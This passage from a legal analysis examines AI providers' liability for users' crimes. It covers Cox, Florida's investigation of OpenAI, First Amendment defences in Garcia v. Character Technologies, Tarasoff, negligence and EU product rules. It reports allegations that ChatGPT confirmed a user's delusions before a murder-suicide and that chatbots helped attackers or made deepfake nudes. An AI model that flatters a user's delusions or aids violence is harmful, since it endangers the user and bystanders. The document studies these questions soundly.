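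Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority should have left room for aiding and abetting liability. She relied on a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts that people intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. In her example, someone who hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot somebody with it intentionally aids the shooting, even without wanting anyone shot. She thought Cox had shown only "mere indifference", which was insufficient.

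Two trial courts soon tested the limits of Cox, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's law firm review, *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, authors alleged that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models included scripts whose only function was to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA answered that the toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge looked at the scripts on their own and let the claim proceed. In Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter, a photographer said that the platform had ignored more than 100 notices. The judge distinguished Cox because the defendant there had at least tried to discourage infringement. Both rulings assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and the Twitter ruling is hard to square with Cox if the case rests on knowledge and inaction.

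Nazemian could matter a great deal for image tools. A general image model has many lawful uses, but a preset button that removes clothes from uploaded photographs might have very few, so a plaintiff would have a much better argument suing over the button alone than over the model.

### Cox outside copyright

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts "profound implications" for generative AI companies. That is fair for claims that a provider helped a user infringe copyright, but the ruling doesn't affect claims that the provider made the infringing copy itself, the theory that succeeded against OpenAI in Munich. The ruling also weakens Anderson's earlier suggestion that a model developer might lose the Betamax defence by having an ongoing relationship with its users, because Cox billed its subscribers every month and still won.

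*Cox* may extend to other areas of intellectual property law. The Court cited it in the patent case *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026) when it held that inducement requires active steps. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) argues that trademark law should probably follow, because judges created secondary liability in both fields from the same common-law principles. If trademark law doesn't change, platforms will be easier to sue under it than under copyright law, although the Court once said the reverse. The paper is cautious about timing, since the Court would probably have to overrule a 1982 decision to abandon liability for knowingly supplying an infringer. One federal judge has already avoided the question by finding that the claim would fail under either standard.

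The case for extending Cox to shootings and fraud is weaker. Thomas described contributory infringement as a doctrine that Congress never wrote into the Copyright Act and the Court was reluctant to expand. Aiding and abetting is a long-established tort in many states, and state judges decide what it requires. The majority also declined to bring aiding and abetting into copyright law, over Sotomayor's objection, and didn't define it.

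However, purpose has been entering civil cases by another route. Hand thought that civil law would hold Peoni liable, and Linda Hamilton was liable in Halberstam for a killing she never wanted. In Taamneh the Supreme Court nevertheless asked whether the platforms had tried to make the attack succeed, which is close to Hand's criminal test. Even California's Casey decision, usually quoted for its requirement of actual knowledge, quotes an earlier court as saying that an aider must decide to take part "for the purpose of assisting another". OpenAI can cite that phrase against the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. A state court could reasonably reject Cox's two-item list and still accept its general point, that continuing to serve a customer doesn't prove that a provider wants what the customer does.

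### Evidence of what a provider wanted

Marketing is the best evidence of purpose, because a company chooses its own advertisements and addresses them to the people it wants as customers. Internal messages can be just as good. If executives discussed how to win users whom a competitor had banned for making nude pictures of celebrities, a jury could infer purpose much as the Court inferred it from the pursuit of Napster's users. General praise for an "uncensored" model proves much less, because novelists, historians and people with embarrassing medical questions also want fewer refusals.

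Revenue is most useful as evidence of purpose when it depends on the abuse. Revenue from a flat subscription doesn't, and neither does revenue from a standard price per word or image, although heavy abusers then pay more. Charging more for the abusive feature comes closer to the inflated prices discussed in *Lauria*. During the January scandal, xAI restricted Grok's image tool on X to paying users. The restriction alone doesn't show whether xAI was selling the abuse, as a plaintiff could argue, or using payment details to make abusers easier to identify, as the company could reply.

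Removing a safeguard is better evidence of purpose than never having built one. In Taamneh and Smith & Wesson, the Supreme Court treated a failure to police customers as inaction, whereas switching off a working filter is an act. The company's reason still matters. It might remove a filter because it wrongly blocked breast-cancer leaflets, or because tests showed that customers left when they couldn't make nude images from photographs of real women. Only internal records will show the reason, so a plaintiff needs to reach discovery.

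Refusals are evidence against purpose, as they are for OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases. A refusal rule could be a sham, for instance if staff knew that adding one word defeated it and did not fix it because usage was rising, but a plaintiff would have to prove that. Ordinary failures, even frequent ones, suggest that the company was trying to block harmful requests but doing it badly.

Account bans are similar, and Cox shows that a company may need very few of them. Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills, which suggests that it cared a lot more about money than about copyright, but the Court didn't think this showed a wish for infringement. Closing an account after reading its contents, as OpenAI says it did in June 2025, is considerably stronger evidence against purpose.

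### Risk, certainty and desire

Someone who releases an image model after testers warn that it will undress strangers may be reckless without wanting users to make such pictures. Recklessness differs from purpose in the provider's attitude toward the abuse. A reckless provider would be pleased if no user ever abused the feature, while an undressing app would go out of business because it depends on that use.

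Sotomayor's standard lies between the two, because she would count near-certainty as intent. Without a limit, her standard could imply that a provider with hundreds of millions of users intends fraud, since it is practically certain that someone will use its model for that. By the same reasoning, every car manufacturer would intend fatal accidents. The Restatement (Third) of Torts suggests a limit, under which near-certainty counts as intent only when the harm threatens a particular victim or a small, localised group. Her gun example satisfies that limit, as would a reviewer's certainty about one user's plan, but statistical certainty about a vast population does not.

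So a plaintiff who can prove only recklessness will usually need a statute like AB 621 or a claim about the provider's own conduct. A prosecutor could try to charge the company directly with a crime of recklessness, such as manslaughter by "culpable negligence" in Florida. Prosecutors would not have to prove purpose, but they would have to prove that ChatGPT's answers caused the deaths, despite the gunman's own decision to shoot.

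### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the conversations that preceded the Florida State University shooting. He compared ChatGPT to a human accomplice. He also filed the state's civil suit on 1 June. The criminal investigation had not publicly led to charges by 29 September, when Rohrer (2026) reported on it in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

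Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime is guilty as a principal. The standard jury instruction requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and said or did something that was meant to help and did help. This test would apply to a friend of the gunman who had sent him the same replies that ChatGPT did.

The friend's help would probably count, and the company's system supplied the same words, so the comparison holds on this element.

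The comparison with a friend begins to fail on the question of knowledge. The friend would have read and remembered months of messages, so a jury could decide that by the last day the friend must have realised an attack was coming. Nobody at OpenAI is alleged to have read the conversations before the attack.

Even the friend might be innocent, because a jury would have to find that the friend wanted the shooting to happen. Someone who suspected the plan and answered out of habit or politeness would be reckless at worst. The comparison seems persuasive because people imagine a friend who understood everything and helped anyway. The transcript alone can't establish that state of mind, and the law doesn't attribute it to a model.

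Prosecutors would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI had the required intent. Under the federal rule, one employee acting within the scope of the job would be enough, while for serious crimes of this kind the Model Penal Code generally requires the involvement of the board or a senior manager. Engineers who trained ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about guns had no particular user in mind. A reviewer who read the plan and deliberately left the account open so that the gunman could continue would qualify, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this in the Florida case. Executives may have wanted longer conversations and more subscribers, but that is different from wanting a massacre, and prosecutors can't prove intent by combining one employee's ambition with another's knowledge.

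Sentencing is awkward too. Florida punishes first-degree murder with death or life imprisonment, and a court can't impose either on a company.

### The September proposal

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier, alongside Mark Glass, the head of the state police agency, called for legislation with criminal penalties for corporations, according to WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026). WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that the legislation would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Courts could impose penalties that can be applied to a company: large fines, payments to victims, a monitor or a suspension of its activity in Florida.

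The control test would also determine which company to charge when several have contributed to a product. A bank that puts another firm's model into its customer-service assistant controls some settings but not the training. A developer that releases its model for download controlled the training but does not control later deployment, so it might escape liability.

Control doesn't establish guilt, however, and the trigger for liability is harder to write. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes", while *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (FOX 35 Orlando, 2026) describes penalties where people use AI products to facilitate crimes. A chatbot can't commit a crime in the legal sense, so a statute with the first wording would have to specify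 whose intent counts, or that no intent is required. A statute triggered by users' crimes would, if it required no fault, make a provider guilty even if its chatbot had only given a gunman opening hours. If it required knowledge, it would adopt Parker's position for one industry, and if it required recklessness, it would resemble a criminal version of AB 621.

Uthmeier asked legislators to act, and Florida's next regular session begins in March 2027. Any bill would also conflict with the White House's recommendation that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models.

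## Free speech as a defence

The law Florida's attorney general wants, like many of the civil claims already in court, would also have to survive the First Amendment, which bars American governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Since New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court has treated damages for someone's words as a government restriction on speech, even when a private person sues. The gun makers couldn't use this defence because they supplied rifles, but much of a chatbot's help consists of words.

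Free speech protection limits liability for the content of speech but doesn't rule it out, as libel law shows. A court will allow such liability only under a recognised exception, such as fraud or incitement, or under a test so strict that few laws pass it.

### Provider, user and reader

Providers and their supporters make three claims about whose right is at stake, often in the same brief.

A provider can argue that the output is its own speech, because its staff decide what the model will discuss and in what tone. Moody v. NetChoice (2024) gives this argument some support. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social networks remove and rank posts, and the Supreme Court explained that compiling other people's posts into a feed can itself be expression. A provider that succeeds with this argument defends its own rights but also accepts the words as its own, which invites liability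 as their author.

Another argument is that the output is the user's speech and the model is only a writing tool. OpenAI argued this in the Walters libel case, calling ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" for content the user owns, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024). Governments can't silence writers by restricting their tools, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But a provider relying on its user's rights has only the protection the user has, and a fraudster has no right to publish a fraudulent advertisement. The argument also fits the attack question badly, because the user wrote only the question.

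Finally, providers argue that users have a right to receive the output, whoever its speaker is. This argument does not require the provider to claim authorship. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Post Office was holding back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court ruled against the government because of the addressee's rights, without needing to decide whether the foreign sender had any. A gunman has a poor claim to information he wants for a murder, but a provider afraid of liability might also refuse a tourist or novelist who asks the same question and has a good claim to the answer.

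### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in a case about a user's suicide. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, a commentary from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, sets out the company's reasoning: the output was neither incitement nor obscenity, courts had consistently dismissed suits that blamed media companies for suicides and killings, and users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Garcia replied that predictive text isn't speech, and that the Constitution wouldn't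 protect output this harmful even if it were (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, 2025). The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* notes that her lawyers also cited a 1983 case about a talking cat.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed on 21 May 2025 that a chatbot is not a person with rights. But she held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, as a beer seller in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) had asserted the rights of young men whom Oklahoma law barred from buying its beer.

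The company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, and Conway found that it had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared the chatbots to video games and social media, which courts protect, without explaining how they were alike. Courts protect video games because they communicate ideas, so she looked for something expressive in the output.

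Conway turned to Justice Barrett's concurrence in Moody. Barrett accepted that an algorithm can carry out a human's expressive decision to exclude a message. She then asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

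Conway left the question of whether the outputs are protected speech for later in the case. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, said the outputs "are not protected speech", which Conway did not hold. Barrett's concurrence is also weak support. No other justice joined it, it raised questions without answering them, and it concerned software that removes people's posts rather than software that writes. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, called Conway's reliance on the concurrence misplaced. Mondaq's *Are AI chatbots protected by the First Amendment* contrasts Conway's scepticism with the Walters ruling of the same month. The Georgia judge in Walters applied the actual-malice rule, which exists only because of the First Amendment.

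The defendants had raised the speech defence against the whole suit, so when it failed, most of the claims went ahead, including one that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Conway distinguished Taamneh because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to this one customer, and she thought Google's internal research on the model's dangers could support an inference of actual knowledge. The claim concerned one company's help to another, so it is of limited use in judging help to a user, but it shows how a plaintiff can answer the argument that a service was routine.

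Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal at once. FIRE supported the request, as did the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The case ended before any appeals court had considered the speech question. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement in principle covered several families' suits. Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view and binds no other court.

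### The scholars' dispute

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution protects what models write through the rights of the companies that shape the output and the users who read it or write with it, so it makes no difference that the model itself has no rights. Law professor Jane Bambauer criticised Conway's treatment of speech in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, written the day after the ruling. Part of Barthold's argument in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) is that if output is mere conduct, the government may decide which answers a model is allowed to give. A state could then forbid chatbots to explain abortion law or criticise the governor, and it is hard to see what constitutional objection would remain.

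Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that nobody communicates through an output. He argues that the listener's right doesn't protect outputs either, because it depends on somebody speaking. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy likewise argue that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it, and that no one at a provider knows what an output says when the model generates it.

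Lamont doesn't settle whether listeners have a right to receive machine-written speech. The foreign propagandists in that case may have had no constitutional rights, but they were people who meant something by their pamphlets. The listener's argument still seems the strongest of the three for ordinary information. A ban on explaining how a gun works keeps a novelist from learning this, whether a person or a machine would have written the explanation. The argument is much weaker as a defence of a provider's other conduct, such as ignoring a flag on a user's account.

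### When helpful words lose protection

If output counts as speech, a plaintiff needs an exception to First Amendment protection. The most famous comes from Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it.

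Brandenburg deals with people who urge a crime, but most accomplices only help, so Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co. (1949) is a closer precedent. Ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to peddlers outside their union, an arrangement that Missouri's antitrust law made criminal. The picketing was peaceful and the placards truthful, but the Court upheld an order against it because the words were an integral part of an illegal course of conduct. Lawyers cite the case for the rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to a crime. It is unclear how closely the speech must be connected to the crime. Read loosely, the rule would cover ordinary information that a criminal happens to use, such as a railway timetable.

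United States v. Hansen (2023) limits this defence. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 people by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. He argued that the federal crime of encouraging or inducing illegal immigration covered too much innocent speech, such as telling a grandmother to overstay her visa. Writing for seven justices, Barrett read the statute as covering only solicitation and facilitation in their traditional criminal-law senses. Facilitation, another word for aiding and abetting, requires intent to bring about a particular unlawful act, and speech with that intent is unprotected.

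The intent requirement could change the civil cases. California's tort of aiding and abetting is usually said to require knowledge rather than intent. If the First Amendment requires intent whenever the help consists of words, Hand's test from Peoni would apply to a chatbot even in states that don't otherwise use it. Hansen doesn't go that far, because the Court was interpreting a criminal statute and had no reason to decide whether the Constitution protects a helper who knows about the wrongdoing but is indifferent to it.

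Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), argues that courts should consider the audience as well as the speaker's intent. A rule based on intent alone would protect one chemistry author and punish another for publishing the same page, depending on a jury's guess about their motives. Volokh would more readily allow liability when a speaker gives facts to a few people, knowing they are likely to use them for a crime. A chatbot's reply goes to one person, so it is closer to this category than a book is, but the provider must still know that the person is likely to use the reply for a crime.

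### A murder manual and a mushroom guide

Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997) is the case plaintiffs most want to use. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry bought it, followed many of its instructions and murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Brandenburg because the book didn't urge anyone to kill imminently. The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who gives detailed instructions intending to help murderers.

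To get a quick ruling on the constitutional point, Paladin had stipulated, or formally agreed, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book to plan and commit murders, and that it had assisted Perry. It expected to win despite these concessions. An AI provider is unlikely to concede as much, so a plaintiff suing one would have to prove knowledge, intent and assistance, which the families in Rice did not have to do.

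The court added that a jury could have inferred the intent without the stipulation, from the book's text and the way Paladin promoted it. That could matter for an app marketed for making fake nude images of classmates. But the judges also warned that the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that somebody could misuse its information, which is much closer to the position of a general chatbot's provider. The case settled before trial, so no jury decided these questions.

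In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), by contrast, two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, partly out of concern for free expression. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

In *Rice*, the information in *Hit Man* worked and Paladin admitted a guilty purpose, whereas in *Winter* the mushroom encyclopedia was wrong and Putnam was innocent. In the attack question, the information is accurate, as in *Rice*, but the provider is ignorant, as in *Winter*. Ignorance seems to matter more, because *Rice* depended on Paladin's intent, not the accuracy of its instructions. But Putnam hadn't written the encyclopedia, and the court's refusal to make publishers check other people's books doesn't obviously protect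 a company whose own system composed the text.

### The Florida State University suits

Under these rules, the answer to the attack question remains protected. Telling someone when a building is busy does not urge them to attack it, so the answer is not incitement under Brandenburg. It also falls outside Giboney's exception for speech integral to a crime, unless that exception covers everyone whose facts a criminal uses. Hansen would require the provider to intend a shooting, and nobody there does. A bank clerk who knowingly helps robbers does not have this defence. The result would change for the provider if a reviewer had read the plan and wanted to help.

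An accomplice claim already requires proof of a guilty state of mind, so the First Amendment adds little to OpenAI's defence against one that is properly proved. It matters much more for negligence claims, where plaintiffs need to show only carelessness, and for statutes such as California's AB 621, under which recklessness is enough.

Public reports describe OpenAI's First Amendment argument in the Florida cases only briefly, alongside its factual-information argument. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes a similar case. It objects to the claim that ChatGPT "advised" the gunman, arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that showed no obvious murderous intent. That description fits the answer about the student union better than the replies about publicity.

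Law360 summarised Joshi's reply as saying that OpenAI "can't hide behind the First Amendment to shield its conduct". Her distinction between speech and conduct works for some of her allegations, because a failure to flag an account or call the police isn't a statement to the user. But if the complaint is that ChatGPT should have refused a question, OpenAI could comply only by changing what the model tells people, and a court would have trouble treating that complaint as one about conduct alone.

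Courts have not yet ruled on this argument, and the first ruling may come in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, predicted in April that those suits could let courts decide whether the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations. OpenAI raised the defence in those cases in November.

The Constitution doesn't protect fraud, so the fraudster can't claim free speech protection for the scam advertisement, although the provider can still argue that it had no fraudulent intent. Pictures also count as speech, but the Supreme Court has excluded sexual abuse images of real children from protection. It hasn't decided how far a state may go in restricting sexual deepfakes of adults, and xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law may test that.

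### Own speech, someone else's information

A provider that defends an output as its own speech can hardly also argue under Section 230 that the output is someone else's. Social networks can more easily make both arguments, because choosing which posts to show can be a network's own expression even though its users wrote the posts. Congress wrote Section 230 to protect that kind of editing.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected this reconciliation in Anderson v. TikTok (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting a dangerous "challenge" from videos that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned from Moody that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are also its own speech under Section 230, which protects only against claims over other people's speech. This reasoning is contestable, since a platform can express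 itself by choosing which videos to recommend without being the author of each one. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), a suit over the Charleston church shooting, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's recommendation algorithms.

Anderson hurts chatbot providers mainly by turning an awkward inconsistency between the free speech and Section 230 defences into a rule. In the Third Circuit, a provider that persuades a court that its output is its own expression has probably lost Section 230 immunity. The loss may be small, because a provider whose model composed the text already had a weak claim to that immunity. It would matter more for a search assistant that mostly selects and quotes other people's pages.

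Section 230 covers words that are somebody else's, so relying on it conflicts with a First Amendment defence that treats the words as the provider's own. Providers can avoid this conflict by relying on their users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did, because that right doesn't depend on who wrote the words. They can also plead the two defences as alternatives, which American procedure allows at the start of a case. To accept the Section 230 defence, though, a court must still be able to identify who else wrote the words.

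In an Illinois case about legal advice, OpenAI argued in May 2026 that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs and can't encourage conduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026). This argument helps against a claim that the chatbot encouraged someone to act. It is also consistent with a defence based on readers' rights, since people have a right to read what a tool produces. But it is hard to reconcile with any claim that the replies are OpenAI's own expression, and Joshi's lawyers could quote it against the company.

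## Negligence and defective design

A claim for aiding and abetting fails if nobody at the provider knew what the user was planning. Most people who sue AI providers over violence therefore also accuse the company of negligence, of supplying a defective product, or both. These claims concern the provider's own conduct and don't require proof that anyone at the company knew of the user's plan or wanted it to succeed. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs don't have to show carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

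Plaintiffs plead these claims alongside aiding and abetting partly because they can't yet see the company's records. The records may show that a reviewer read the user's plan, which would support the accomplice claim, or that nobody looked, which would support only the negligence claim. Insurance is another reason. California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful wrongs, so a victim who proved only knowing help might find that the insurer owed nothing. Coverage matters more in a suit against a small image app than in one against OpenAI.

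Suits over suicides set the pattern for these claims. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old combined strict product liability with negligence. Garcia had raised the question of whether a generative chatbot can be treated like a consumer product a year earlier, although Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, describes Raine as apparently the first test of it. Complaints over harm to other people now make much the same claims. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) puts negligent entrustment first, followed by negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn.

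### Duty to strangers

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. The people a violent user hurts are usually strangers to the provider, and American courts start from the rule that nobody has to protect strangers from someone else's crime. They make exceptions when the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner, or when the defendant's own conduct created the danger.

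In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. A teenager racing after him forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its broadcasts, which urged listeners to hurry, had created the risk. In Olivia N. v. NBC (1981), by contrast, a California appeals court rejected a negligence claim over a televised assault that young attackers had allegedly copied, because the broadcaster had not incited anyone.

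Much therefore depends on what the plaintiff alleges. If the claim is that OpenAI should have called the police, the gunman created the danger and the plaintiff needs to show a special relationship. If the claim is that ChatGPT's answers made an attack more likely, the case looks more like Weirum, although giving a neutral answer about opening hours is very different from offering prize money for a race.

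Florida's rule is more generous to plaintiffs. In Garcia, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found no authority for treating Character Technologies as if it had custody of Sewell Setzer, which would have created a special relationship. Judge Conway still found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a duty, because in Florida a duty arises whenever an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that the defendant is in a position to control. OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the Florida State University gunman planned doesn't fully address that test, which concerns the general risk rather than one user's intentions. OpenAI has a better argument on control, because it controls ChatGPT but had no control over the gunman. Garcia also concerned harm to a user, so a court would have to extend it to cover bystanders.

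### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

The best-known American duty to protect strangers comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this can mean warning the victim or calling the police.

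The court soon limited the duty. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a county released a violent teenager who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A later statute similarly limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

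Mark Stacey invoked this rule against OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI answers that it has no "special duty to warn" of the kind a psychotherapist has.

OpenAI has the stronger argument under existing law. Its reviewers aren't clinicians, and Thompson is a serious obstacle even to claims against therapists. The credible threat that the reviewers allegedly found would probably have to be a threat to people whom OpenAI could identify, such as the pupils of a particular school. OpenAI's point that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist is less convincing. Tarasoff rests on the therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient, and some plaintiffs complain that ChatGPT acts as a therapist without a licence. It would be odd if the missing licence, which they treat as part of the wrong, excused OpenAI from a duty that licensed therapists bear.

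Plaintiffs might also argue that OpenAI took on a protective task when it set up a team to refer threats to the police. People who volunteer for such a task can be liable for doing it carelessly, but generally only if they increased the danger or somebody relied on them. Reliance seems hard to show here because people in Tumbler Ridge had never heard of the team.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

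Strict liability developed for physical goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas, as in the mushroom encyclopedia case. In Garcia, Conway therefore separated the claims about how the app worked from those about the ideas it contained, drawing on Brookes v. Lyft (2022). In Brookes, a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not its ideas.

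Some of Garcia's allegations were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design, including that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and used characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, announced that the language model itself was a product, which goes further than the order.

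Her distinction works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to a model's tendency to agree with its users, or to a complaint that ChatGPT should have refused the attack question, because both concern what the model writes. A complaint that ChatGPT had no way to detect a dangerous pattern across months of conversations is more plausibly about design.

Courts in California disagree about whether social media platforms are products. A federal judge decided in 2023 that some of the platforms' features were enough like physical goods to support product claims. But in the K.G.M. case, the judge held that the platforms were not products, so the jury never considered those claims, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs still won on negligence, so losing the product argument needn't end a suit, though it does force the plaintiff to prove carelessness.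 *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order grouping suits against OpenAI, doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, since its title is only an administrative label.

### The user's crime

A plaintiff must also show that the provider's fault caused the injury, and the provider will argue that the user's crime broke the causal connection. Something another person does between the defendant's fault and the injury is called an intervening act. It doesn't release the defendant if it was foreseeable, meaning that a careful person would have anticipated it. Suppose a hotel clerk gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and the stranger robs the guest. The hotel can be liable even though the robbery is a deliberate crime, because keeping out robbers is a main reason for guarding keys. If the stranger instead used the room's telephone to defraud somebody abroad,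 few courts would hold the hotel liable.

Providers can hardly say that violence by users is unforeseeable in general, since they write rules against it and train their models to refuse. A harder question is whether the crime would still have happened if the model had behaved differently. Unlike accomplice claims, negligence and product claims normally require that the harm would not have happened without the fault. The argument that the user could have found the same information elsewhere is therefore stronger here, and it would probably defeat a claim over the answer about the student union.

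### The Soelberg and Adams suits

The connection is closer if the chatbot helped produce the motive. On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. Both estates sued OpenAI that December. They allege that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusion that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. They blame both GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users and a memory feature that carried the delusions from one conversation to the next.

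Neither estate's case depends on Soelberg having asked for help with a killing, so defective design fits much better than complicity. If the plaintiffs can prove that the product strengthened the belief that drove him to kill, his act was hardly independent of the defect. OpenAI could still argue that his illness would have led him to kill without ChatGPT. Law360 reports that the suit over the North Carolina murder plot similarly alleges that ChatGPT fuelled the woman's delusions about her husband before writing the plan.

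Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued in California state court, where its case is part of the coordinated group. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, and OpenAI asked Chief Judge Seeborg, the judge in Bouck, to dismiss or pause that suit in favour of the state one. The Colorado River doctrine lets federal courts step aside for a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

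The ruling decided where and when the claims would go forward. Seeborg didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective, whether OpenAI owed anybody a duty or what caused either death. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg as observing that failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew about, and that the risk of violence to oneself may differ from the risk to others. This could matter later because evidence that OpenAI knew its model could endanger suicidal users would not prove that it knew of a danger to their relatives.

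### Europe's new product rules

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 requires member states to treat software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Because a substantially modified product counts as new, an older chatbot could come under the new rules after a major update. Free open-source software is outside the directive unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

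A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and its cybersecurity, among other things. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive eases that proof in several ways:

- A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
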